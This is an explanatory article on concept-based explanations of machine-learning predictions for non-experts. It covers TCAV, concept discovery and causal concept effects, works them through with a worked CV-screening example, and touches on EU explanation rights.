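# Explaining Model Predictions to Non-Experts Through Concepts and Their Causal Effects

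## What it means to explain a prediction through concepts

A concept-based explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model produced a certain output, given in words that people already use for the thing in question, such as "eight legs", "long work experience" or "yellow belly". It is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. Most models take in pixels, fragments of words or columns of numbers and turn them into an output through a very long series of calculations. An explanation in those terms can be exact and still be useless to someone who has never trained a model. Concept-based methods translate it into familiar words, but the translation can fail because the stated reason did not cause the output or because the reader misunderstands it.

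An image classifier labels a picture of a small animal "spider". One way to explain the label is to highlight the pixels that did most to raise the score for "spider". If those pixels are on the legs, a non-expert learns where the evidence was but has to guess what it was. It could be the number of legs, their length, the hairs on them or the shadow underneath. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller (2017) made up a dialogue about such a picture. A person asks why the image was labelled "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The person learns which property counted and what value would have pointed to the other label, and can guess the label of the next picture by counting the legs. When the person then asks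 how the program got to eight, it highlights the legs it counted.

In the deliberately idealised dialogue, the program classifies animals by features such as the number of legs. A real network that gave the same label might have relied on a web in the background instead, yet the explanation "Because it has eight legs" would sound just as good.

### The basic terms

A concept is a property of an input that people have a name for, while a raw feature is a unit that the model takes in directly, such as a pixel or a word fragment. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) start from the gap between the two, observing that models handle pixels, graphs and text fragments equally well, while people talk in higher-level units that mean something to them. Because the meaning of a concept comes from people, a model may have no internal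 quantity that corresponds to "looks professional", even if the phrase is natural to a recruiter.

The remaining terms are easier to see in a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose an employer screens CVs with this rule:

score = 0.2 + 0.5 × (long experience) + 0.1 × (degree)

Each concept counts as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not, and the employer invites everyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant with both a degree and long experience scores 0.8, one with long experience alone 0.7, one with a degree alone 0.3, and one with neither 0.2. Among applicants with a degree, 80% have long experience, compared with 30% of those without one. The rule starts from the concepts, which skips a step that is hard in practice. A real model would normally start from the text of the CV, unless its builders had made it a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes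 its output from them alone.

One applicant, Maria, has a degree and two years of work experience. She scores 0.3 and gets no invitation. "Maria was not invited because she lacks long experience" is a *local* explanation, which covers this one prediction. "Long experience determines who gets an invitation, and a degree never does" is a *global* explanation, which covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. Bjøru and colleagues also count explanations of a subgroup, such as all applicants under thirty, as global.

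An *intervention* sets a concept to a chosen value, instead of looking for cases that happen to have it. If we write a degree into every CV, leave everything else unchanged and run the rule again, some scores rise by 0.1 but no invitations change. In causal inference, this intervention is written do(degree = 1), where "do" marks that the value no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. Someone who only *observes* the applicants would see that 80% of those with a degree get an invitation, against 30% of the rest, and would think that the degree gets them invited.

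A *counterfactual* is about a single case that has already happened. It is what the model would have output for this same input had one concept been different. Had Maria had long experience, she would have scored 0.8 and got her invitation; had she lacked the degree, she would have scored 0.2 and been no worse off. (Much of the explainable-AI literature uses "counterfactual explanation" more loosely, for a similar input with a different output, say another applicant much like Maria who got in. Bjøru and colleagues keep the word for the causal sense.)

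Degrees and long experience may go together because older applicants have had time for both. Age is then a *confounder*, a factor that influences both a concept and the output and so makes them move together. Alternatively, a degree may help people get jobs that they stay in. Long experience is then a *mediator*, a factor through which the degree has some of its effect. The 80% and the 30% are consistent with either explanation, but the right advice to a school-leaver depends on which one is true. If age explains the pattern, a degree will not help anyone get past this screen. If degrees lead to long careers, a degree may eventually help, but editing one line of a CV would not reveal that effect.

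These explanations concern the model's prediction, which Bjøru and colleagues distinguish from the thing being predicted. The pixels cause the model to label the image "spider" without causing the animal to be a spider. Likewise, the reason Maria scored 0.3 is not evidence that she would do the job badly.

### True of the model, and understood by the reader

Bjøru and colleagues say an explanation should be *faithful*, meaning that it accurately describes what made the model give its output, and understandable to the person who receives it. The CV rule illustrates why they treat these qualities as independent.

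Suppose an applicant with neither a degree nor long experience is rejected by an email that gives the missing degree as the reason. That explanation is easy to understand, and most people would find it plausible, but it is false. With a degree, the applicant would have scored 0.3 and still been rejected. Someone who believed the email might spend three years on a qualification that counts for little under this employer's rule.

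The sentence "Your degree added 0.1 to your score" in Maria's email, on the other hand, is exactly true. But Maria wants to know about the invitation, and she would be wrong to conclude that a degree helps people get one, because no applicant's invitation depends on having a degree. Bjøru and colleagues write that a faithful explanation "will equally mislead" if the reader misinterprets it. The source code of a model with a million parameters would also be perfectly faithful, but it would not explain anything to her.

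Improving one quality can also damage the other. Bjøru and colleagues point out that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it matches what they expected. A method that selects explanations for being understandable can therefore end up confirming what its readers already believed. The false email would probably be rated as clear, because employers are known to like degrees. This is a reason not to judge explanations by asking people how much they like them.

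### What people expect from a "because"

Miller complained that most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuition of what a good explanation is, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. The main lesson of Miller's survey for AI is that people want to be given only a few causes, and want those causes to explain why one outcome occurred rather than another.

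Miller argues that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened *rather than* something else, which they often leave unsaid. Miller calls this alternative the foil. The foil determines what counts as an answer, even for the same applicant with the same score. Maria may be asking why she got no invitation when her old classmate did. The classmate has the same degree and ten more years of work, so the answer is experience. If she asks why she scored 0.3 when her brother scored 0.2, the answer is the degree. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that Miller wrote with colleagues, takes a practical point from the philosopher Peter Lipton: a question with a foil is often easier to answer than a bare "why", since the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases and doesn't have to discuss, or even know, the other causes.

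People also rarely expect the complete cause. They pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and Miller stresses that biases affect the choice. This is convenient for anyone designing explanations for non-experts, but a little dangerous. Naming one cause is fine when a model has two concepts and one dominant weight. But when sixty concepts each shift the score slightly, an explanation that names only two is selective, and someone can slant the selection without writing anything false. Bjøru and colleagues list strategically narrowing an explanation's scope among the biases that a faithful explanation must avoid.

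Miller reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations of an event unless the generalisations are themselves explained causally. Miller also describes evidence that people imagine alternatives when they judge causes. Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two balls colliding near a gate, asked what would have happened without the collision, and tracked their eyes. The participants' gaze followed the path the ball would have taken. Miller accordingly puts why-questions at the top of a three-step ladder. Answering a what-question requires only associations between events. Answering a how-question requires interventions, which show what would stop the event from happening. Answering a why-question requires counterfactuals, because it involves undoing something that did happen and working out what would have followed.

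The simplest concept explanation is a list of concepts, such as long experience, a degree and living in the city. The list may only show which concepts tend to accompany an invitation, but a reader who expects causes will take it as a list of causes. Maria's younger sister would then enrol at university, believing that a degree would help her get an invitation. Bjøru and colleagues build their method on this expectation. They argue that if readers will interpret an explanation causally anyway, it should be causally valid, so that they understand it correctly without lengthy instructions.

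The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it is indirect. Miller surveyed how people explain events and behaviour to each other, and suggests this as a good starting point for explanations from machines. To connect the two, Miller draws on de Graaf and Malle's claim that people give artificial agents human-like traits and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. The idea that people read causes into a list of concepts from software is a prediction that only experiments with such lists can test.

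### Who needs the explanation, and for what

Non-experts here are people without training in machine learning, though they may know a great deal about the subject of the prediction. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, covers both laypeople, such as drivers who oversee a self-driving car, and specialists in other fields, such as doctors, judges and bankers. None of them can use an explanation that mentions gradients or layers, but they otherwise have little in common. Developers mostly want explanations to debug and improve a model, while Jin and colleagues found that other users' aims vary even within one task. For example, a house seller may want to know what would raise the predicted price, and an estate agent may want to know why the prediction differs from the agent's own.

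A driver needs to know quickly whether the car has detected the cyclist ahead. A doctor needs to know what an AI-suggested diagnosis is based on, to decide whether to trust it or their own reading when the two disagree. A patient may face an error that nobody has noticed. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, gives the example of a medical examination that comes too late because of a miscalculation. The patient and the doctor may also not share a vocabulary. "Spiculated margin", the spiky edge of some tumours, is a concept to a radiologist but means nothing to most patients.

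Applicants like Maria have several needs at once, and these call for different concepts. Only things she can change will help her do better next time, but if she suspects discrimination, she needs to hear about her age or sex because she cannot change them. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who says that a right to correction requires that people can see errors, and that a right against discrimination requires that they can see which factors went into the decision. According to Miller, the people who understand the model best are poorly placed to choose the concepts because they are bad judges of what a lay user will find useful.

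European law gives some of these people a right to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes its ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a case in which an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that, under the EU's data protection regulation, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to giving a counterfactual. The EU's AI Act adds another right. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* text, people affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask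 the organisation using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only if no other EU law already provides it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the high-risk list includes software for filtering job applications, and that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. High-risk systems already in use on that date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant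 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

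## Choosing concepts and finding them in a model

To explain a prediction through concepts such as "stripes" or "long experience", researchers must first choose the concepts and find out how the model represents them. They get concepts in three ways. They can write a list of named concepts themselves. They can search the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next, for recurring patterns and name those patterns afterwards. Or they can ask a language model to propose concepts for the task.

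A written list of concepts limits what an explanation can reveal. If a classifier recognises basketball photos mainly by the players' jerseys, but the list contains only "ball", "hoop" and "court", the explanation will leave out the jerseys. Bjøru and colleagues warn against choosing concepts according to what should guide the model, because the list can then hide behaviour that the explanation should expose.

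### TCAV: a concept as a direction

The historical starting point is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed for networks that are already trained. The user defines a concept by supplying examples of it. To find out whether "striped" matters when a network labels a picture "zebra", the procedure runs as follows:

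1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures per concept, which they took from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. If the layer has *m* neurons, each picture becomes a list of *m* numbers, or a point in *m*-dimensional space.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector *v*. Scale it to length 1.
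4. Take a picture *x* of a zebra and calculate how fast the network's "zebra" score would change if its activations moved a tiny distance along *v*.
5. Repeat this for all the zebra pictures and report the share for which the change is positive.

Write f(x) for the picture's activations at the chosen layer and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the "zebra" score. Step 4 then calculates a directional derivative:

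S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each neuron, and the dot product adds up these rates, weighted by how much each neuron contributes to the concept's direction. Step 5 gives the final result:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra pictures)

If S(x) is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a score near 1 means the concept shifts the classification towards the class, a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect, and a low score means it has a negative effect.

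Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

They also tested the method in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" or "cucumber" into photos, made the captions wrong at different rates, and trained four networks on the results. They then tested each network on photos without captions to see whether it relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture also rose.

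### Why a high score does not establish a cause

The TCAV score ignores how strongly a concept affects the output, as the hiring rule from the introduction shows. We can treat the rule as a tiny network whose layer has one neuron for each concept. The rule's score rises at a rate of 0.5 along the "long experience" direction and 0.1 along the "degree" direction. The TCAV formula counts only the signs of these rates, and both are positive for every applicant, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.0, even though a degree never changes who gets an invitation.

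The direction can also be wrong. Suppose the employer drops the degree from the rule, and an analyst uses a common shortcut to find the "degree" direction, subtracting the average activations of applicants without a degree from those of applicants with one. Because 80% of applicants with a degree have long experience, against 30% of those without one, this direction also points partly towards long experience, by 0.5 for every 1 towards a degree. Moving along it raises everyone's score, so "degree" again gets a perfect 1.0, even though the rule now ignores it.

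A linear classifier might avoid the tilt here because the degree neuron alone separates the two groups, but real networks rarely have a separate neuron for each concept. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes the same objection from Goyal and colleagues, that a model that has learned to recognise lines can get a high TCAV score for colour if lines and colour tend to occur together.

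Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, produced this error on purpose. They trained a network on photos of skin lesions, then tested it on photos to which they had added the image of a microscope lens, mostly alongside melanomas. The network could not have learned to rely on the lens, because it had never seen one in training. Yet as the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test photos rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe (a classifier that tries to read a concept off a layer) attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens, and concept activation vectors also gave it a high share. Their method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts at once, and gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers. It also calculates how much variation none of the listed concepts explains, which can help an auditor notice that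 the list is missing something. But ICON doesn't intervene on anything, and its estimates were inexact in simulations with known answers. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is complete disagreement, its average error at two internal layers was 0.22 and 0.34, compared with 0.39 and 0.52 for the best alternatives.

Bjøru and colleagues compared TCAV with the effect of editing the input, using a classifier that labels photos of celebrities as attractive or not. Among people labelled not attractive, "arched eyebrows" got a TCAV score of 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. But when they used an image generator to add arched eyebrows to photos of young people in this group, the label changed with a probability of only 0.034 for women and 0.003 for men. Part of the gap comes from the measures, since TCAV counts any rise in the classifier's score for "attractive", however small, while an edit counts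 only if it changes the label. That doesn't explain why removing arched eyebrows changed the label more often than adding them, with a probability of 0.085 for women and 0.214 for men. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that correlated concepts distorted the TCAV scores, although flaws in the generated photos may have contributed.

Other researchers have found problems with using directions to represent concepts and measure their effects. TCAV extrapolates from an infinitely small step along a concept's direction, so *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) proposes moving the activations a finite distance and measuring the new output. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested directions from linear classifiers on artificial birds that a network could tell apart only by their parts. In one network, this method gave the wings a negative effect when the true effect was positive. According to *Explaining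 Explainability* (2024), a concept's direction can also mix in other concepts, depend on where in the picture the concept appears, and have no equivalent in the next layer.

### The pictures that define a concept

TCAV users choose the example pictures, and that choice can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a network that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene, once with concept labels from the photo collection ADE20K and once with labels from another collection, Pascal. They used a simple method that predicts the network's output from the labels. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal.

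Ramaswamy and colleagues then fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.078. The two vectors for "box", for example, were almost unrelated, although each was reasonably good at recognising boxes in its own collection. The researchers suspect that the vectors differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal photos and 0.5% of the ADE20K photos. They recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data, but an outside auditor may not have that data.

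Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are typically harder to learn than the scenes or species they are used to explain. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network recognises the bed and infers the room from it, which is hard to believe if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise the concepts and compared their precision with that of the scene network. On a scale where higher means easier to learn, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The gap was wider for a collection of bird photos, with 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its main explanatory concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

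The network may still respond to something that the label only partly matches, such as a pane of frosted glass. The explanation then mislabels a real cue. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Based on an experiment with people, they also advise using no more than 32 concepts.

### Patterns found inside the model

Discovery methods don't need a written list of concepts. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues presented ACE, which cuts about 50 pictures of a class into pieces at three levels of detail and runs each piece through the network. It groups pieces with similar activations, discards the outliers and gives each group a TCAV score. For the basketball class, jerseys scored higher than the ball. When the researchers checked 50 of the training photos, 48 contained a jersey.

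Ghorbani and colleagues tested the scores by deleting concepts from pictures. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right. This is better evidence of a causal role than a TCAV score alone, but pictures with holes in them are unlike the network's normal inputs, so the holes themselves may cause some of the errors.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead break the activations down mathematically. They take many crops from pictures to which the network gives the same label, including its mistakes, and put the crops' activations into a table A with one row per crop. They then look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

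A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W

W holds a small number of recurring patterns, and U records how much of each pattern every crop contains. No entry in W or U is negative, so each crop is a sum of patterns that never cancel each other out. If a pattern makes no sense to a person, the method can split it into simpler ones at an earlier layer. In one example, a network labelled a photo of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential patterns looked like dirt and ski pants, and people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow.

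A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each set of activations from just a few of them. The dictionary is not unique, as indicated by the title of a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz and Dantas (2026) tested such dictionaries on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, checking whether the patterns they had matched to that attribute responded to the change. Matching a human concept to several patterns worked consistently better than matching it to one, and dictionaries of moderate size gave the most interpretable results.

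People have to name the concepts these methods find, as they did when they called groups of image crops "dirt" and "ski pants". Ghorbani and colleagues found that people recognize a group more reliably than they agree on its name. Their 30 participants could pick the odd one out among six image pieces 99% of the time, but when they had to describe a group in one word, only 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The choice of name matters because a reader who is told "face" rather than "person" will expect the model to fail on a photo taken from behind.

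Researchers also use language models to write the names and then score them automatically. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in the scores to choices made in building such a pipeline. A high score may therefore depend as much on how the pipeline was built as on how good the name is.

### Discovered concepts that change the output

A concept found in a model may be easy to name but have little effect on the model's predictions. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) examined ConceptSHAP, an earlier method that looks for concepts from which a model's predictions can be reconstructed. For a BERT language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, ten such concepts reproduced 95.84% of the predictions. Removing one of them changed that figure by an average of 0.06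 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues blame confounding, in which a text produces several patterns in a model's activations but only some of them affect the output. A method that rewards concepts for predicting the output cannot distinguish the patterns that affect it from those that don't.

Their alternative, HI-Concept, builds removal into the search. They define the impact of a concept *c* on an input *x* as

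I(c, x) = (output with c set to zero) − (output with c left as it is)

and train the concept finder to minimise a total loss, a number that measures how far it is from its goals:

L = L_rec + L_reg + λₑ L_enc + λ_c L_cau

L_rec penalises concepts that fail to reproduce the model's predictions, and L_enc penalises those that fail to reproduce its activations. L_reg keeps the concepts distinct from each other and close to real examples. The new causal term, L_cau, is the negative of the total size of the changes in output when concepts are set to zero, so minimising the loss favours concepts with a large impact. The weights λₑ and λ_c set how much the last two terms count.

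On the film reviews, HI-Concept reproduced 94.53% of BERT's predictions, and removing a concept now changed that figure by 9.47 points on average. On news articles, adding the causal term doubled the average impact from 0.029 to 0.058, while the share of reproduced predictions went from 99.92% to 99.90%. The larger impact is partly expected because the training rewards it, so the more informative result is that accuracy fell by almost nothing.

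A relevant concept can have low impact if another concept carries the same information and can stand in for it. Two ConceptSHAP concepts for the news articles each had an impact of 0.000, but they shared ten keywords, including "first", "new" and "Australia". Zhao and colleagues also remove concepts from a reconstruction of the activations, so the result may differ from what the model would do with an article that lacked those concepts. In their human study, four annotators marked the words they thought had caused each label, and HI-Concept gave those words twice the score that ConceptSHAP did. This shows agreement with what people expect, but the model may have relied on other words.

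### Concepts proposed by a language model

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) start from words, which removes much of the naming problem. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o list visible attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak" and "yellow legs" for a green heron. They then used a segmentation model to find and outline each attribute in the photos. They kept an attribute if it appeared in at least 15% of its class's photos and the outlined areas covered enough of the object. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, this left 3,602 concepts. They built a vector for each concept from the outlined pieces and estimated its influence by blanking out the matching region and measuring the drop in the class's probability.

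To test whether the results were recognisable, the researchers showed 58 people a photo with one concept highlighted and asked them to find the same concept among five candidates from the same class, each illustrated by examples. Participants also said whether they recognised each candidate and described it in one or two words. The researchers measured agreement on names by how similar in meaning different people's descriptions were, and did the same for ACE and for MCD, another discovery method.

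| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the highlighted concept | 72% | 58% | 34% |
| Recognised the candidate concepts | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

ConEx did best on all four measures, including the last, where lower is better because different concepts should get different names. Participants still failed to recognise about three in ten of its concepts. ACE did far worse here than in its own odd-one-out test, probably because telling a wheel from random scenery is easier than telling apart five concepts from the same kind of object.

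These results are about people, and GPT-4o proposed the attributes without examining the network. GPT-4o describes what herons look like, but the network may rely on the reeds behind them. The segmentation step checks only that an attribute is visible. Elisha and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the concepts by covering them up one after another. Its performance fell somewhat faster with ConEx's concepts than with ACE's. But this test cannot reveal a cue that is missing from the list. The researchers also warn that social biases in the language model can carry over into the explanations. For a hiring model, GPT-4o might propose "professional tone" and leave out the postcode that the model uses.

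## Measuring how much one concept changes a prediction

An applicant who learns that a hiring model uses postcodes will want to know how much the postcode matters. The direct way to find out is to change the concept, keep everything else the same and measure how much the output changes. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defined this quantity and named it the causal concept effect. The effect is hard to estimate because we rarely have two real CVs or photos that differ in only one concept.

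### The causal concept effect

Take a model f, an input X and a concept C that changes from the value c to the value c′. The causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where E stands for the average over all inputs. The formula compares the average output after someone sets the concept to c′ in every input with the average output after someone sets it to c. For a model that scores several classes, the effect is a list with one number per class.

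The hiring rule shows what the "do" contributes. Since 80% of applicants with a degree have long experience, against 30% of the rest, the average scores are

with a degree: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

without a degree: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

Applicants with a degree score 0.35 higher on average than those without one. Suppose that age alone explains why degrees and long experience go together, so that experience confounds this comparison. With experience held fixed, every applicant scores 0.10 more with a degree than without one, so the CaCE of a degree is 0.10. The other 0.25 comes from long experience, which adds 0.5 to the score and is 50 percentage points more common among applicants with a degree (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). If having a degree did lead to long experience, some of that 0.25 would count towards the degree's total effect.

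CaCE is a global measure. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined a local version for a single input x, the individual causal concept effect or ICaCE:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), same circumstances as x] − f(x)

The "circumstances" are everything else that shaped the input, such as what happened to a reviewer at a restaurant and how the reviewer writes. Maria's ICaCE is +0.5 for gaining long experience and −0.1 for losing her degree. Under the hiring rule, each of these changes has the same effect on every applicant's score. In most models the effects vary, and an average can hide the variation. If a degree raised half the scores by 0.2 and lowered the other half by 0.2, its CaCE would be zero even though it changed every score.

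Goyal and colleagues showed that a plain comparison of a model's average outputs can be far from the causal effect. They trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and coloured each bar red or green. Because they had drawn the bars themselves, they could repaint each one and measure the effect of colour exactly. In one set, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The network ignored colour, so the true effect was 0.00, but the gap between its average outputs for red and green bars was 0.21, and colour had a TCAV score of 0.76. In another set, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red. The network relied on colour, with a true effect of 0.58, but the gap was 1.00.

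Outside such a toy world, someone has to decide which concepts to hold fixed and which to let change, and that takes a diagram of what causes what. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Level Model Interpretation From the Causal Aspect*, argue that CaCE may be unreliable if the diagram is wrong, so they try to learn the diagram from data. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* has the same aim for language models. Its method enlarges a small set of texts with chains of altered copies, then looks for causal links among the concepts. This removes the need for an expert's diagram, but errors in the altered copies can produce wrong links.

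### Writing an altered example

The most direct way to estimate a concept's effect is to generate the same example with and without the concept. For images, Goyal and colleagues trained a generator that takes the concept as one of its inputs. They run it twice with the same random numbers, once with the concept switched on and once with it off, to produce two images that should differ only in the concept. The classifier scores both, and the average difference in scores over many pairs is the estimated causal concept effect (CaCE).

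They tried this on photos of bathrooms and showers, after pasting the same cut-out object into 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers. The true effect of the object was 0.694, and the generated pairs gave an estimate of 0.651. But a local explanation needs a twin of a particular real photo. When the researchers started from real photos, the estimate fell to 0.345, about half the true effect.

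A generator can also pick up the correlations it is meant to remove, for example by adding a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest testing the generator with a made-up concept that cannot affect the classifier. On coloured digits, their estimate for such a concept was 0.003, close to the correct value of zero. This does not prove that the other estimates are right, though a large value would have shown that the generator was bad.

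For text, a language model can write the twin. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, start with a text, the desired change and a causal diagram of the concepts:

1. Use the diagram to find the confounders.
2. Ask the language model to change the chosen concept and keep the confounders as they are.
3. Run the explained model on both texts and subtract the original output from the new one.

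To estimate how service affects a predicted star rating, one can edit the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to read "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The change in the predicted rating is the estimated individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of service. Averaging this effect over many reviews gives the causal concept effect (CaCE). The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

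Comparing a model's predictions before and after a rewrite typically fails because the rewrite changes something besides the concept. A language model that adds ten years of experience to a CV may also tidy the prose, and the hiring model may respond to the prose. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that such flaws can seriously bias the estimates for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human preferences. To reduce this bias, *RATE* has the language model change the concept and then change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both texts have then been through the language model, so whatever it does to the prose should largely cancel out, unless it tidies the prose more when changing the concept than when changing it back, or vice versa.

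### Finding a similar real case

Matching compares the original text with an existing text instead of a newly generated one. From a pool of texts whose concept values are known or predicted, an analyst keeps those that have the new value of the concept being studied and picks the one most similar to the original. The analyst then runs the explained model on both texts and takes the difference between the predictions. According to Gat and colleagues, matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating a new text.

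The estimate depends on how similarity is defined. To estimate how much Maria's degree changed her score of 0.3, the analyst needs a similar applicant without a degree. One such applicant has two years of experience, as Maria does, and scores 0.2. This match gives the correct estimate, that losing the degree would lower Maria's score by 0.1. But the applicant who most resembles Maria in age and writing style may have ten years of experience and score 0.7. That match wrongly implies that losing her degree would raise Maria's score by 0.4.

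One solution is to predict the concepts in every text and accept only matches that agree on every concept except the one being studied. Another is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings can come from a general-purpose model or from an encoder fine-tuned (trained further) on the task itself. A fine-tuned encoder should place two CVs close together if they are alike in ways that matter for hiring, even if one applicant writes about sailing and the other about chess.

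Matching usually fails because the pool contains no good match. Gat and colleagues trained an encoder specifically for matching and tested it on restaurant reviews. The average error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.52 with an ordinary pool and 0.09 when they added the correct altered reviews to it. With the ordinary pool, averaging over the ten best matches instead of using only one reduced the error to 0.46. Using too many matches made the estimates worse because the additional ones resembled the original less.

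### Erasing the concept from the activations

Erasure changes the model's activations rather than its input. It requires access to the model's internals and examples labeled for the concept. LEACE, one of the methods that Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested in *LIBERTy*, removes everything that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The rest of the model then computes an output from the edited activations. The difference between this output and the original is the estimated effect of removing the concept.

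Erasure makes sense only for concepts that can be absent. For example, a patient may have no headache, but erasing "female" does not produce a male applicant. Toker and colleagues therefore used LEACE only on symptoms of disease. The edited activations may also be unlike any that the model produces from real text. Abraham and colleagues point out this risk for interventions on internal states in general.

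Changing activations can disturb unrelated concepts too. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured this for a related technique, which pushes activations from one concept towards another. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective version scored 0.56 for success at the intended change, but it also spoiled 21% of the correct answers about a third concept it was not meant to change. A gentler version spoiled only 6%, but its success score was 0.16. If an edit also alters other concepts, the analyst cannot attribute the whole change in output to the intended concept.

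Most of these methods work on one concept at a time, but *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses erasure to search for the smallest sets of concepts that are causally relevant to an image model's output.

### Painting the concept out of a picture

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) removes concepts from the photo itself, using only the photo and the classifier's scores. It works much like Elisha and colleagues' ConEx. A language model names the concepts, a segmentation model outlines them, and a concept's contribution is the drop in the original label's score when its region is removed. But OCCAM makes a new list of concepts for each photo, and it fills the outlined area with plausible background instead of blanking it out.

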